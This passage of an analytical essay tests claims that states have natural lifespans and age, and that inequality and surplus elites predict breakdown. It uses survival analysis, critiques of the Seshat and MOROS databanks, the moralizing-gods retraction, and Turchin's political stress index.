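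| | Seshat (Equinox 2020) | MOROS | CrisisDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | A polity, or one phase of it | A state | A societal crisis |
| Size | 374 polities | More than 440 states | 168 crises |
| Period | About 10,000 BC to AD 1900 | 3100 BC to AD 2021 | Prehistory to post-industrial times |
| What counts as an ending | Conquest, a new dynasty or a division made by the compilers | A major change in a state's form, function or sovereignty | No ending required; coders record consequences |
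| Main bias | Omits many short-lived polities and splits long-lived ones | Mixes changes of rulers with collapses and omits hard-to-date cases | Contains only crises that historians noticed |

### The moralizing-gods retraction

The standard warning about missing data in this field comes from a study of religion. Moralizing gods are gods believed to punish people for wronging one another. One theory holds that belief in such gods made large societies possible by helping strangers cooperate. Whitehouse, François and colleagues tested this theory with Seshat data in *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* (*Nature*, 2019). They found instead that moralizing gods appeared only after societies had grown to around one million people.

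Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, checked the original paper's data and computer code. Of the 801 observations used in the statistical tests, 490 (61 percent) were recorded as "unknown" or "suspected unknown". The code changed all of these to "absent", which the original paper did not mention. Most of the gaps came from societies of under a million people, many of which had no writing.

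Suppose a region's records of belief in moralizing gods, century by century, read unknown, unknown, unknown, present. If the unknowns are recoded as absent, the belief seems to begin in the century when someone first wrote it down. Since large societies are more likely to have writing, the belief will seem to appear after a society grows, no matter how old the belief is. In the recoded data, moralizing gods first appear in Hawai'i when Europeans arrived and described them. Only one of the twelve regions in the main test had a known absence before the first known presence.

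When Beheim and colleagues left out the unknowns, or filled them in by standard statistical methods, moralizing gods appeared in much less complex societies. Moving the gods' first appearance back by a single century reversed the original finding. The data also assigned conquered regions their conquerors' populations, so the recorded population of the Deccan in India rose from a few thousand to around 20 million within a century. After Beheim and colleagues removed the six regions where the gods had arrived with conquerors or missionaries, they found no clear difference in the growth of complexity before and after the gods appeared. They consider this consistent with religion and political institutions developing together, step by step.

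One early defence, *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods*, argued that the critics had mishandled the spread of moralizing gods from societies that were already complex. In 2021 the team retracted the paper, accepting that they should have marked the belief as "absent" or "inferred absent" in the databank where evidence supported it, instead of turning unknowns into absences during the analysis.

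The team then reviewed the records with specialists and wrote 210 pages explaining its codes. The revised article, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, reports that the corrections did not significantly change the main findings. *Big Gods and big science* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022), a reply to commentators, concludes that warfare and productive farming drove the growth of both large societies and moralizing religion. Some of the original critics objected that the team had simply relabelled most of the gaps as inferred absences. The team answered that the critics had not consulted the 210 pages, and that it had kept "unknown" for the Mande people of the Inland Niger Delta, where the evidence supports no inference either way.

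The review is a clear improvement, because anyone can now look up an inference and dispute it. But a single inference can cover more than thirty centuries of data. For the Paris Basin, the team inferred that morality was not religion's main concern at any time from 3200 to 27 BC, because it was not the main concern of any known pre-Christian polytheism in Europe. That may well be right, but a careful researcher would run the analysis with the inferred codes and again with those codes treated as unknown. If the finding holds only with the inferred codes, it depends on the coders' judgement.

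### Historians' objections

Slingerland, Monroe and colleagues, a group of historians and archaeologists, had broader complaints about the data behind the *Nature* paper. In *Historians Respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)*, they reported that 63 percent of the polities had no named expert reviewer for either of the two sets of variables they checked, although the *Nature* paper described expert input at every step for religion and ritual. The files listed Vesna Wallace, a scholar of Buddhism, as having vetted 49 polities from Mongolia to Cambodia. She told the historians that she had vetted none, though she later co-wrote the *Nature* team's 2022 reply.

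For anyone studying change over time, the historians' most serious charge is "data pasting", copying a code from one period into later ones without new evidence. For the Middle Yellow River Valley in China, they counted 110 codes on religion and ritual that rested on only 16 separate observations. A comment about ritual under the Shang dynasty supplied the code for every polity from 1122 BC to AD 1643. They also describe "data filling", in which an assistant uses a general book to answer a specific question. One assistant coded Buddhism in Mongolia under the Qing partly from a passage about monks' daily alms rounds, a practice the historians say did not exist there.

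Copied codes could distort a test of collapse in two ways. A society that weakened over 300 years will look unchanged until the next fresh observation, when the whole decline will appear as a sudden drop. Copying also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A statistician who treats 16 observations as 110 will calculate margins of error about 2.6 times too small.

Whitehouse, Turchin and colleagues on the Seshat team rejected the criticism in *A New Era in the Study of Global History Is Born*, attributing it to misunderstandings or misrepresentations of their methods. The historians had compared Seshat's codes for 12 Chinese polities with those in the Database of Religious History, a rival project that Slingerland heads, and found agreement in under a third of cases. In *They call it coding errors*, Turchin complains that Slingerland counts every difference as a mistake in Seshat. He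 says one of the rival's entries gives a single "yes" on whether supernatural beings monitored behaviour for the whole period from 1750 to 850 BC, although part of that period left no records about religion. Seshat divides those centuries into four phases and explains its codes.

Turchin has a point, since disagreement between two databases does not show which is wrong. But his reply concerns one region, and in the comments below it Slingerland called Seshat's early Chinese data "pretty good" and said the main problems were vetting, pasting and filling. That is hard to reconcile with the historians' paper, where some of the harshest examples come from early China. Still, the count of 16 observations behind 110 codes does not depend on who is right about Chinese religion.

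Slingerland also said that his group had examined only the religion and ritual variables, so its findings do not show that Seshat's figures on population or government are equally weak. But according to the *Nature* paper, assistants could gather such facts with less supervision, and experts reviewed them later. Researchers who need those variables should therefore look for copied codes themselves.

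### Language models as coders

Coding by hand is slow, and giving the assistants' work to a language model would be much cheaper. *HiST-LLM* (2025), a benchmark from the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, tests models' knowledge of history against a part of Seshat with 36,000 data points. Early results were discouraging. Peter Turchin's website lists a January 2025 news report headlined "AI models struggle with expert-level global history knowledge". Models have become much stronger since, so those results are a poor guide to what one could do at the end of 2026.

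Even a high score on such a test would leave doubts about using a model as a coder. The test takes Seshat's codes as correct, so a model scores higher by repeating Seshat's mistakes than by correcting them. Seshat's data is also public, so newer models may have been trained on the answers. According to the benchmark's description, more information exists on Western history and recent periods. Models will therefore probably make more errors on other regions and earlier periods, where the databanks already have most of their gaps. The worst error would be a confident "absent" where a specialist would write "unknown", which could repeat the mistake in the *Nature* paper thousands of times.

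A better test would use societies that no databank has covered. A model and a human assistant would code them from the same books and articles, and specialists would grade both sets of codes without knowing which was which. Until a model does well on this test, it is safer to limit models to finding relevant passages and spotting copied codes, with people checking the results.

### Checks to run before using a dataset

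1. Write down the exact release and the date of the download, and keep a copy of the file.
2. Read the codebook's definition of every field in the test, especially any field named "collapse" or "end".
3. Sort the endings into conquests, changes of rulers, compilers' divisions and collapses before calculating a rate.
4. Count the unknowns and see whether they are concentrated in small, early or unwritten societies.
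5. Run the test without the unknowns, then with all of them as "absent" and again with all of them as "present".
6. Count the separate observations behind the codes, and treat copied codes as one observation.
7. Pick twenty records at random and ask a specialist to check them against their sources.
8. List well-known cases that the dataset leaves out, and work out whether adding them could change the result.

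## Testing for a lifespan and for ageing

The lifespan claim and the ageing claim are both about how a state's risk of ending changes as it grows older. Doctors and engineers measure such risks for patients and machine parts with methods called survival analysis. Several researchers have applied these methods to states, and they disagree about ageing.

### Hazard rates and survival curves

Samuel Arbesman, a complexity scientist, analysed 41 ancient empires in 2011. A table in Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* gives the duration of each one, which is enough to work out how many ended in each century of life. (An empire listed at exactly 100 years counts here as ending in its first century.)

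| Century of life | Standing at the start | Ended during it | Chance of ending | Share of the 41 left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 41 | 18 | 44% | 56% |
| Second | 23 | 8 | 35% | 37% |
| Third | 15 | 6 | 40% | 22% |
| Fourth | 9 | 5 | 56% | 10% |

The last column is the survival curve, the share of states that reach a given age. The column before it is the hazard rate per century. Endings drop from 18 to 5 only because fewer empires are left to end. Among those still standing, the chance of ending stays around 40 percent. The 56 percent in an empire's fourth century is based on nine empires, and one fewer ending would have made it 44 percent.

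States that still exist belong in the calculation too. The United States, for example, contributes 250 years of survival and no ending. Leaving out all surviving states discards their years of survival and makes states look more fragile than they are.

The simplest possibility is that the hazard never changes. Suppose a state has the same small chance λ of ending every year. To last t years it has to survive t times in a row, so its chance is (1 − λ) multiplied by itself t times. For small λ this is very close to

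S(t) = exp(−λt)

where exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. Statisticians call this an exponential distribution. The average lifespan is 1/λ, and half of all states have ended by 0.69/λ.

The formula also shows that, if the hazard is constant, an old state is no more likely to end soon than a young one. The chance that a state aged t lasts another 50 years is S(t + 50) / S(t) = exp(−50λ), which does not depend on t. With an average lifespan of 220 years, that chance is 80 percent.

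A constant hazard can arise simply from random shocks. Suppose a serious shock arrives about once every 20 years on average, and each has a 9 percent chance of toppling the state. The hazard is then 0.45 percent a year at every age, which gives an average lifespan of about 220 years. Ageing would mean that the 9 percent rises as the state gets older. But a rising hazard rate alone can't show whether states are ageing or shocks are becoming larger or more frequent, for instance because a state's neighbours have grown.

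### Forty-one ancient empires

Arbesman found that a constant hazard of 0.46 per century describes his empires well, and he put their average lifespan at about 220 years. At that rate, 63, 40, 25 and 16 percent of them would survive one, two, three and four centuries. The actual shares are 56, 37, 22 and 10 percent. According to Discover, he accepted that more complicated equations would fit the data more precisely, but his equation needs only one number.

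The same table is also evidence against the claim that empires last about 250 years. If they typically lasted between 230 and 270 years, most of the 41 empires would fall in that range. Only two do, the Visigoths at 240 years and a late Babylonian kingdom at 250, and a constant hazard predicts two or three. The shortest-lived empire on the list, that of the Yuen-Yuen in Central Asia, lasted 30 years, and Elam lasted a thousand.

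John Glubb, who popularized the 250-year figure, saw a pattern partly because of how he chose his dates. He dated the end of the Roman Empire to AD 180 and the end of the Ottoman Empire to 1570, centuries before either fell. In a passage reprinted in Isegoria's *The Lives of Empires*, he compares the lifespans of empires to those of people, who live seventy years on average although some die in infancy and others at ninety. He also says there that immense changes in transport and warfare have made no apparent difference to how long empires last. Anyone who uses his figure to argue that AI will shorten the life of the United States has to explain why AI would affect it when, by Glubb's account, earlier technologies apparently did not.

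Arbesman's result also has weaknesses. He used a list that Rein Taagepera compiled in the 1970s, which stops at AD 600 and dates each empire from its "adulthood" rather than its founding. Rome reaches adulthood around the year 0 and lasts four centuries, so the long growth of the Republic is missing. The list is therefore a poor guide to the risks that young states face.

A constant hazard of 0.46 per century predicts that eight or nine of the 41 empires on Taagepera's list would end within 50 years, but only two did. Either young empires were safer than a constant hazard implies, or others that ended early were left off the list. Later studies with far more data faced the same ambiguity.

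### A larger list with the same shape

Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the exercise with 168 empires from the last five thousand years. They lasted 298 years on average, with a median of 210 and a standard deviation of 310. An exponential distribution with the same mean would have a median of 207 (0.69 times the mean) and a standard deviation of 298.

He then ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the data and a theoretical curve. The p-value was 0.71, meaning that if the curve were right, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 71 percent of the time. This figure is somewhat inflated because he estimated the curve's average from the same data. He also points out that a high p-value does not prove the curve correct. Still, the data show no sign of a cluster around 250 years.

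Studies differ more on the average lifespan than on the shape of the distribution. *Contact Inequality* (2020), a paper on how long alien civilizations might last, fits an exponential distribution with an average of 336 years to past human civilizations, but describes its sample as neither representative nor unbiased. Part of the difference between the averages of 220, 298 and 336 years must come from what each compiler counts as one state. Ciliberti's source counts Rome and Byzantium as single entities that each lasted over a thousand years, but it counts every Chinese dynasty separately, so a rebellion that installs a new ruling family ends a state in China but not in Byzantium.

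Chinese dynasties are nonetheless the best case for a natural lifespan. In Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, the ecologist Chi Xu says that Chinese dynasties of the past two millennia had an upper limit of around 300 years, and that Chinese middle-school textbooks teach this. The Han exceeded that limit, ruling for over 400 years from 202 BC to AD 220, unless their brief overthrow in AD 9 split them into two dynasties. Kemp mentions a study of 22 Chinese dynasties which found that their durations followed a power law, in which very long durations are more common than in an exponential. A power law implies that the hazard falls with age, whereas an upper limit implies that it rises. With only 22 cases, though, quite different curves can look like a good fit.

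The same goes for "civilizations", which are even harder to date than states. *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences* reports that the futurist Anders Sandberg, in a 2023 chapter, concluded that civilizations do not age, and it reaches the same result with its own data. But Harper, in *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences*, found that civilizations between 3000 BC and AD 1000 have a survival curve like that of humans in rich countries, where most deaths come late. Sivadas, in *Statistical Nature of Civilizational Threats*, observes that what counts as a civilization, and where it begins, depends on one's purpose. Until researchers agree on a definition, states are the better unit for this test.

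### The case for ageing

The strongest evidence that states age comes from *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023). The study used 324 states from MOROS, leaving out modern ones, and separately 291 polities from Seshat. In both datasets, the risk of termination rose steeply for about two centuries after a state formed and then stayed roughly level.

They call this the saturating-risk model. One way to write a hazard of this shape is

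h(t) = m(1 − exp(−t/a))

where m is the level at which the risk settles and a controls how quickly it gets there. With a at 70 years, for example, a new state starts with almost no risk, reaches half the final level at about 49 years and 94 percent of it at 200.

Scheffer and colleagues compared their model with several others, including a constant hazard, using the Akaike information criterion (AIC). A lower AIC is better. The score falls as a model fits the data more closely and rises with each extra adjustable parameter. Saturating risk had the lowest score. A constant hazard scored badly because it predicts that many states end soon after their foundation, but such states are scarce in both databanks, and the most common lifespan is around 200 years.

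If they are right, the ageing claim is partly true, but the lifespan claim is still false. A natural lifespan requires a risk of death that keeps climbing, as it does in human ageing. According to Washington State University, a person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, so it rises more than thirtyfold between the ages of 60 and 95, and hardly anyone lives far past 100. The risk for states stops climbing. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021), a review of research on extreme human lifespans, explains that a hazard that never exceeds some fixed level cannot impose a maximum age. A few states can therefore last for a very long time by luck.

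The United States passed the age of 200 in 1976. On this evidence, its age gives no reason to think it is in more danger at 250 than it was then, or will be at 300. Someone who thinks it is weakening needs another argument, such as rising inequality or failing institutions. Scheffer and colleagues suggest such mechanisms for a state's first two centuries, but their data consist of dates and cannot show which mechanism was at work.

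### Missing young states

A state that fell after fifteen years may have left no inscriptions, coins or palaces, and historians might have called it a revolt. Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, gives the example of the English Commonwealth, an eleven-year republic that a compiler could easily treat as an interruption of the monarchy. If databanks miss many short-lived states, young states will look safer than they were, and the hazard will seem to rise with age even if it never did.

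Wand built a model of this in two parts. States end at a constant hazard λs, and the chance that researchers record a state which lasted t years is 1 − exp(−λp t), which is near zero for the shortest-lived states and near certainty for the longest-lived. The durations in a databank should then follow

f(t) ∝ (1 − exp(−λp t)) × exp(−λs t)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor describes the record and the second describes the states.

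This fits MOROS almost as well as saturating risk does. The AIC difference is about 1.1 in favour of saturating risk. Since both models have the same number of adjustable parameters, the data are only about 1.7 times as probable under saturating risk, which is too small a difference to choose between them. The gap is slightly larger on Seshat, but Wand still considers the fit reasonable.

The near-tie is less surprising once one works out the hazard that a researcher would calculate from Wand's incomplete record. Dividing f(t) by the share of recorded states that last beyond t gives

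h(t) = λs(λs + λp)(1 − exp(−λp t)) / (λs + λp − λs exp(−λp t))

This is zero at age zero and approaches λs as age increases. Suppose the true hazard is 0.5 percent a year at every age, and λp is 1 percent.

| Length of a state's life in years | Chance that researchers record it | True yearly hazard at that age | Apparent yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22% | 0.50% | 0.15% |
| 50 | 39% | 0.50% | 0.25% |
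| 100 | 63% | 0.50% | 0.36% |
| 200 | 86% | 0.50% | 0.45% |
| 300 | 95% | 0.50% | 0.48% |

The apparent hazard triples between the ages of 25 and 200 and then barely changes, much as in the 2023 study, even though states in this imaginary world do not age. But this result requires a third of all the states that ever existed to be missing from the databank. That seems quite possible for small states in regions without writing, but it is a strong assumption for Europe or China.

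Wand's formula also exactly matches what a complete record would show if every state began with a protected period of varying length, during which it could not fall, and then faced a constant hazard of 0.5 percent. In the example, the protected period would average 67 years. Fitting the formula therefore cannot show whether young states really were safe or whether those that fell young are missing from the record, and adding more dates of the same kind to MOROS would not help.

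If missing states cause the apparent rise, it should be weaker where chroniclers recorded every petty kingdom than where archaeologists depend on ruins. Scheffer and colleagues found similar patterns in Europe, the Americas and China, which differ greatly in how much writing survives. This is some evidence against that explanation. A proper test would first sort states by how well they are documented. Researchers could also count the short-lived states that appear in their neighbours' inscriptions and letters but in no databank.

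Modern data avoid the problem because recent government failures are well recorded. *Cliophysics*, a study of political systems in African countries, found that many had a U-shaped risk of failure, which was high at the start, then fell and later rose again. Being new was therefore a disadvantage for these systems. This is imperfect evidence about ancient states, since a change of regime can leave the state intact and many of these countries had only recently gained independence. But it shows that new political orders can be fragile, and that this is easy to see when the record is complete.

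The way the datasets were compiled gives more reason for suspicion. Seshat's sampling by century lowers the apparent hazard for young polities, and its splitting of long-lived polities raises it for old ones, so a hazard that rises with age in Seshat is weak evidence of ageing. MOROS may also omit some short-lived realms, and it shares entries with Seshat, so it offers only partial confirmation. Wand does not claim to have refuted the 2023 study, and early ageing is best regarded as unproven.

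### Mixing frail and robust states

All of these studies pool very different states, which creates a bias in the other direction. For example, a sample might contain 50 frail states, each with a 1 percent chance of ending each year, and 50 robust ones, each with a 0.2 percent chance. These chances stay constant as the states age, and the average hazard starts at 0.6 percent. After 200 years about 7 frail states and 34 robust ones remain, and their average hazard is 0.33 percent. A researcher who did not know about the two kinds would conclude that a state becomes less likely to end as it ages.

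Mixing can therefore hide ageing. If every state weakens over time but the frail ones end early, the two effects could cancel and keep the overall risk flat. That could be why Arbesman and Ciliberti found a constant hazard, and why the risk in the 2023 study levels off after two centuries. This is a fair defence of the ageing claim, but it doesn't support a 250-year lifespan. Whether or not individual states aged, their endings did not cluster around that age.

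Mixing also cannot explain the rise in the first two centuries, because the average hazard across a mixture of states with constant hazards always falls. Only real ageing, bigger shocks or a faulty record can make it rise.

To learn more, researchers would have to compare similar states, such as those of similar size in the same region, and check whether the older ones fell more often. But with a few hundred states spread over nearly four thousand years, each group would soon become too small to give a clear answer.

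### Do empires rise and fall on a common curve?

A newer version of the ageing claim concerns territory. Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, argue that empires grow, peak and shrink because the burden of running them increases exponentially. They call this burden the chronophage, or time-eater. In their model the area x of an empire changes according to

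dx/dt = r x (1 − exp(αt))

where r is the rate of expansion and α is the rate at which the burden grows. The term in brackets starts out positive in the distant past, reaches zero when the empire is at its largest, and then turns negative. They fitted the resulting curve to fourteen empires, including the British, Mongol and Mughal empires and Nazi Germany, and the match is close in most cases.

Finding a close match was not very hard, because they chose empires that had risen and fallen and adjusted three numbers to set the shape of each curve. They also smoothed away some of the sharpest drops, including Portugal's loss of 90 percent of its territory between 1820 and 1822, reasoning that these drops probably reflect how compilers reported the figures. But Brazil declared independence in 1822, so Portugal's drop was real, and a theory of gradual burdens has trouble explaining such a sudden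 break.

The fitted values of α are a bigger difficulty. For Britain, the burden doubles about every ten years, and the paper cites similar growth in the number of colonial officers. For the Islamic Caliphate, it doubles every 1,300 years, four times the length of the fitted period. For Imperial Japan, it doubles every month, which is faster than any administration grows. The Japanese curve rises until 1944 and then drops sharply, and the obvious cause is that Japan was losing a war.

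Roman and colleagues say their model of imperial decline applies only to a single coherent project of expansion, without major changes of regime or strong rivals during the rise. They judge that Rome, Byzantium, the Ottomans and Ming China, among others, do not qualify. They exclude Rome because it built its administration as it grew and then held its territory for a long time. Since the model leaves out some of the longest-lasting states, it cannot show whether states in general age.

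Ciliberti roughly measured the size of each of his 168 empires by how many present-day countries it covered. Those that lasted more than three centuries shrank, on average, in the last fifth of their lives. Most empires were shorter-lived, and these grew to their full size and stayed there until they ended, with no visible decline to serve as a warning.

### Checking the LessWrong forecasts

The 2022 LessWrong series forecasts a 31 percent chance of collapse by 2033 and a 92 percent chance by 2070. These forecasts can be compared with history by converting each probability into a constant yearly hazard. A 31 percent chance over 11 years means a hazard of 3.4 percent a year, since exp(−0.034 × 11) is about 0.69. A 92 percent chance over 48 years means 5.3 percent a year.

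| Basis | Yearly hazard | Chance over 11 years | Chance over 48 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ciliberti's average of 298 years | 0.34% | 4% | 15% |
| Arbesman's average of 220 years | 0.45% | 5% | 20% |
| A deliberately high figure | 1% | 10% | 38% |
| LessWrong forecast for 2033 | 3.4% | 31% | – |
| LessWrong forecast for 2070 | 5.3% | – | 92% |

The two forecasts are roughly 7 and 12 times higher than Arbesman's rate. States that faced such hazards throughout their existence would last 30 years on average under the first forecast and 19 under the second. The rate in the third row allows for ageing, with a higher risk among states over 200 years old. It is more than double Arbesman's rate but still far below both forecasts.

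Even the historical rows overstate the risk of collapse, because they count every kind of ending. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* uses a computer simulation of agrarian states in the Old World. About 30 percent of the simulated states broke down from within, and growing neighbours annexed the rest. If real states ended in the same proportions, Arbesman's rate would imply a 1.5 percent chance of internal breakdown over 11 years and 6 percent over 48. These figures are only illustrative, and they may understate the risk for a superpower, because the largest empires in the simulation all broke down from within. An internal breakdown also need not lead to a lasting loss of complexity.

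Two differences make the comparison inexact and would justify a higher starting figure than the table gives. The series' loose definition of collapse includes events that a state can survive. The forecast also covers large parts of the West as well as the United States, so it could come true in more ways. The right way to find the starting figure would be to count how often rich countries have had civil wars or hyperinflation, which the series does not do.

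If the baseline is Arbesman's 5 percent, about 26 of the forecast's 31 percentage points for 2033 have to come from AI, which requires evidence that AI makes states more likely to fail. It would be particularly useful to measure how far social cohesion dropped in places where recommendation systems arrived early, compared with similar places where they arrived late, and how much more often states fail after a drop of that size. Multiplying the two effects would give an estimate of the extra hazard, which would have to be a sevenfold increase for the forecast to hold up.

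The forecast can also be checked against events since 2022. Recommendation algorithms and AI-written spam also affect countries other than the United States. If they exposed thirty rich, heavily online countries to a hazard of 3.4 percent a year, about one of those countries should collapse each year, or four by the end of 2026. None has. If the countries' risks were independent, the chance of seeing no collapses at that rate would be about 2 percent. The author could answer that the harm builds up slowly, so that the hazard was low in 2022 and will be much higher by 2033. That is coherent, but the danger would then come from accumulated damage, and the age of the United States would be irrelevant to the argument.

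## Testing whether inequality and surplus elites predict breakdown

A state's age is a poor guide to its risk of breakdown, so people who think the United States is weakening need other evidence. They usually cite inequality and a surplus of people who expected elite careers. The pressure claim holds that societies with both break down more often than others, and the theory behind it is detailed enough to write as an equation.

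### From crowded land to civil war

Jack Goldstone set out structural-demographic theory in a 1991 book on revolutions and rebellions in early modern England, France, Turkey and China. He compared a revolution to an earthquake, in which pressure builds up slowly until some event releases it. The event, such as a police killing or a lost war, is close to unpredictable. The pressure is easier to measure, and in a farming society it builds up roughly like this:

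1. The population outgrows the land, so peasants have less to farm and wages fall.
2. Cheap labour and high rents enrich landowners and merchants, and more families can afford to educate their sons for high office.
3. The number of offices barely grows, so more and more candidates fail (elite overproduction) and the elite splits into factions.
4. The state spends more on its army and administration, while poor taxpayers and uncooperative elites hold its revenue down.
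5. Frustrated elites organize angry commoners against a government that can no longer afford to suppress them or buy them off.

Turchin later put the theory into equations and extended it to industrial countries, where a surplus of workers replaces the shortage of land. In *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, Turchin and Korotayev (2020) regard conflict within the elite as the most important driver of instability. They point out that many golden ages were golden only for the elite, who lived well because everyone else's wages were low. On this theory, a very unequal society can stay calm for a long time if its elite is small and united.

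### The political stress index

Turchin measures the pressure with an index that Goldstone first proposed, which multiplies three terms:

Political stress = popular distress × elite competition × state fiscal distress

Turchin and Korotayev give the version for the United States. Orlandi, Hoyer and colleagues built a simpler one, with a single measure for each term, in *Structural-demographic analysis of the Qing Dynasty (1644–1912) collapse in China* (2023).

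| Term | Formula for the United States | Main American data | Measure for Qing China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular distress | (1/w) × urban share of population × share aged 20 to 29 | Wages and census figures | People per unit of farmland |
| Elite competition | e / (s × ε) | Calculated from wages | People per top examination degree |
| State fiscal distress | (debt / GDP) × share who distrust the government | Treasury figures and Pew surveys | Deficit divided by revenue |

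Here w is the relative wage (a worker's wage divided by GDP per person), e is the elite's share of the population, s is the number of government jobs per person, and ε is the average elite income divided by GDP per person.

Turchin and Korotayev do not count American elites or look up their incomes. They assume that e grows whenever the relative wage is below a certain level, because low wages leave more profit for people to get rich on. They then divide what workers do not receive among the elite:

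ε = (1 − λw) / e

where λ is the share of the population in the labour force. Putting this into the formula for elite competition gives e² / (s(1 − λw)). Doubling the number of elites therefore quadruples the term, since twice as many people compete for the same posts and each has half as much income.

To see the effect of the multiplication, suppose that half the people in a hypothetical country are in the labour force, and that s, the urban share and the share of young adults all stay constant.

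| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative wage (w) | 1.0 | 0.8 | −20% |
| Elite share of population (e) | 5% | 7% | +40% |
| Average elite income (ε) | 10 | 8.6 | −14% |
| Debt as a share of GDP | 60% | 75% | +25% |
| Share who distrust the government | 60% | 72% | +20% |

Popular distress rises by 25 percent, elite competition by 63 percent and fiscal distress by 50 percent. Their product grows to 3.1 times its earlier value, although no input to these terms changes by more than 40 percent. An average of the three terms would have risen by only 46 percent. Multiplying them assumes that each pressure makes the others more dangerous, which is plausible but needs separate evidence.

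The answer also depends heavily on how one measures the elite. Suppose a researcher finds that elite incomes in the same country rose by 40 percent.

| Elite numbers | Elite incomes | Elite competition | Stress index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up 40%, as modelled | Down 14%, as modelled | × 1.63 | × 3.1 |
| Up 40% | Up 40%, as measured | × 1.00 | × 1.9 |
| Unchanged | Up 40%, as measured | × 0.71 | × 1.3 |

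Something similar happens with real American data. *The structural-demographic theory revisited* (Georgescu, 2023) replaced the modelled elite figures with measured ones. In Turchin and Korotayev's model, elite incomes peak around 1987 and then fall steeply, but in census data the share of income going to the top fifth of households rose steadily. To measure elite numbers, Georgescu tried households earning over $150,000, which became more common, and law students, whose share of the population stayed level until 2009 and then dropped. The original index climbs steeply after 2010, but it stays flat with the household data and is mostly flat with the law student data, apart from a peak in 2010.

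Georgescu's measures have a weakness too, because a household that earns $150,000 has mostly succeeded, while the theory is about people who tried and failed. A law graduate who drives a taxi belongs in the count of would-be elites but does not appear in that figure. The number of applicants per post would be a better measure. Still, Georgescu is right that Turchin and Korotayev never checked their elite figures against data. The three pressures in the American index consist largely of one wage series, which enters several times, together with debt and distrust, so they are less separate than they look.

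### The 2010 forecast

Turchin made his best-known prediction in a one-page letter to *Nature* in 2010. He predicted that the United States and western Europe would become less stable over the next ten years, even though violent unrest had been declining for 25 to 40 years, depending on the country. A year later Steven Pinker published *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, which argued that violence had declined in both the long run and the short run.

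To assess the forecast, Turchin and Korotayev used an archive of yearly event counts for more than 200 countries. They counted anti-government demonstrations (peaceful gatherings of at least 100 people) and riots (violent ones of more than 100) up to 2018. In the United States and Britain, both became roughly ten times as frequent after 2010, and there were also sharp rises in France, Italy and Spain. Riots were more common than demonstrations in the United States in the late 1960s, but after 2010 peaceful demonstrations outnumbered riots five to one.

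The forecast was right about the direction and was more accurate than extending the existing trend would have been. But it is hard to say what would have refuted it, because it included no number and Turchin and Korotayev do not say how small a rise would have counted as failure. A continued decline presumably would have, though by 2010 the counts were so low that they had little room to fall.

Other explanations also predict a rise. Turchin and Korotayev describe a separate cycle in American violence, with peaks around 1870, 1920 and 1970 and another due around 2020. They left it out of the forecast to keep the model simple. But adding 50 years to the 1970 peak would have given much the same prediction without any data on wages or elites.

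The timing of unrest in Europe also fits the theory poorly. Before 2010, unrest peaked at different times in the five countries, but afterwards it rose in all of them almost together. Pressures that build up slowly inside each country should not normally peak in the same few years. A shared cause, such as the 2008 financial crisis or the spread of social media, would explain this more easily. Turchin and Korotayev say that modern countries are too interconnected to be independent cases, and at the time they had full models only for the United States and Britain.

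Georgescu also checked how closely the theory's inputs track American demonstrations from 1946 to 2018. The relative wage, government debt, distrust and the share of young adults together explain about 18 percent of the variation. Other causes account for the rest, as one might expect if triggers matter, so the index is a weak tool for forecasting.

Few other researchers have tried to test the theory. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026), in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, found 35 works mainly about it. Sixteen apply it to cases. Only two set out to test it, Georgescu's paper and a retrospective in which Turchin and Korotayev assess their own work. Most of the applications report a good fit without specifying what would have counted as a bad one.

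Turchin has since made another forecast that others can check. *Work on Structural-Demographic Theory*, a list on his website, includes a 2025 paper in which he and Georg Orlandi project political stress in Japan to 2050 and promise to assess the results in ten years. They project several paths, depending on government policy. Several paths make it more likely that one will match events by luck, so they should state in advance which path follows from which policy and how much unrest would prove each path wrong.

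### Civil war under the Qing

The study of Qing China is a better test in one respect, because it includes quiet decades as well as violent ones. Orlandi and colleagues, including Turchin, divided the years from 1640 to 1910 into 28 decades. They listed 57 internal wars and gave each decade a point for every year of every war. They compared these scores with the stress index, droughts, famines and foreign wars.

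The stress index accounted for about half of the variation in internal war. The other factors had no significant relationship with internal war. The index's level in one decade was also the best predictor of internal war in the next. The index peaked in the 1840s, just before the Taiping Rebellion of 1850 to 1864, in which over 20 million people died.

The leaders of the Taiping Rebellion fit the surplus-elite theory well. Ambitious men in Qing China spent years preparing for the civil service examinations. At one of the highest levels, the pass rate fell from about 6 percent in 1691, when 2,500 candidates competed for 154 degrees, to about 3.5 percent in 1850, when 6,000 competed for 209. Hong Xiuquan, who led the rebellion, had failed the examinations four times, and his cousin Hong Rengan had failed them five times.

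The statistics are less decisive than the biographies. Farmland grew by less than a tenth between 1600 and 1887 while the population more than tripled, so people per unit of farmland closely tracks population. The number of top degrees also lagged behind population, so people per degree follows much the same curve. The product of the two is roughly proportional to the square of the population. The study can therefore show that crowding came before civil war, but not easily that crowding among elites mattered separately. Orlandi and colleagues do report that no single term, or smaller combination of terms, fits as well as the full index.

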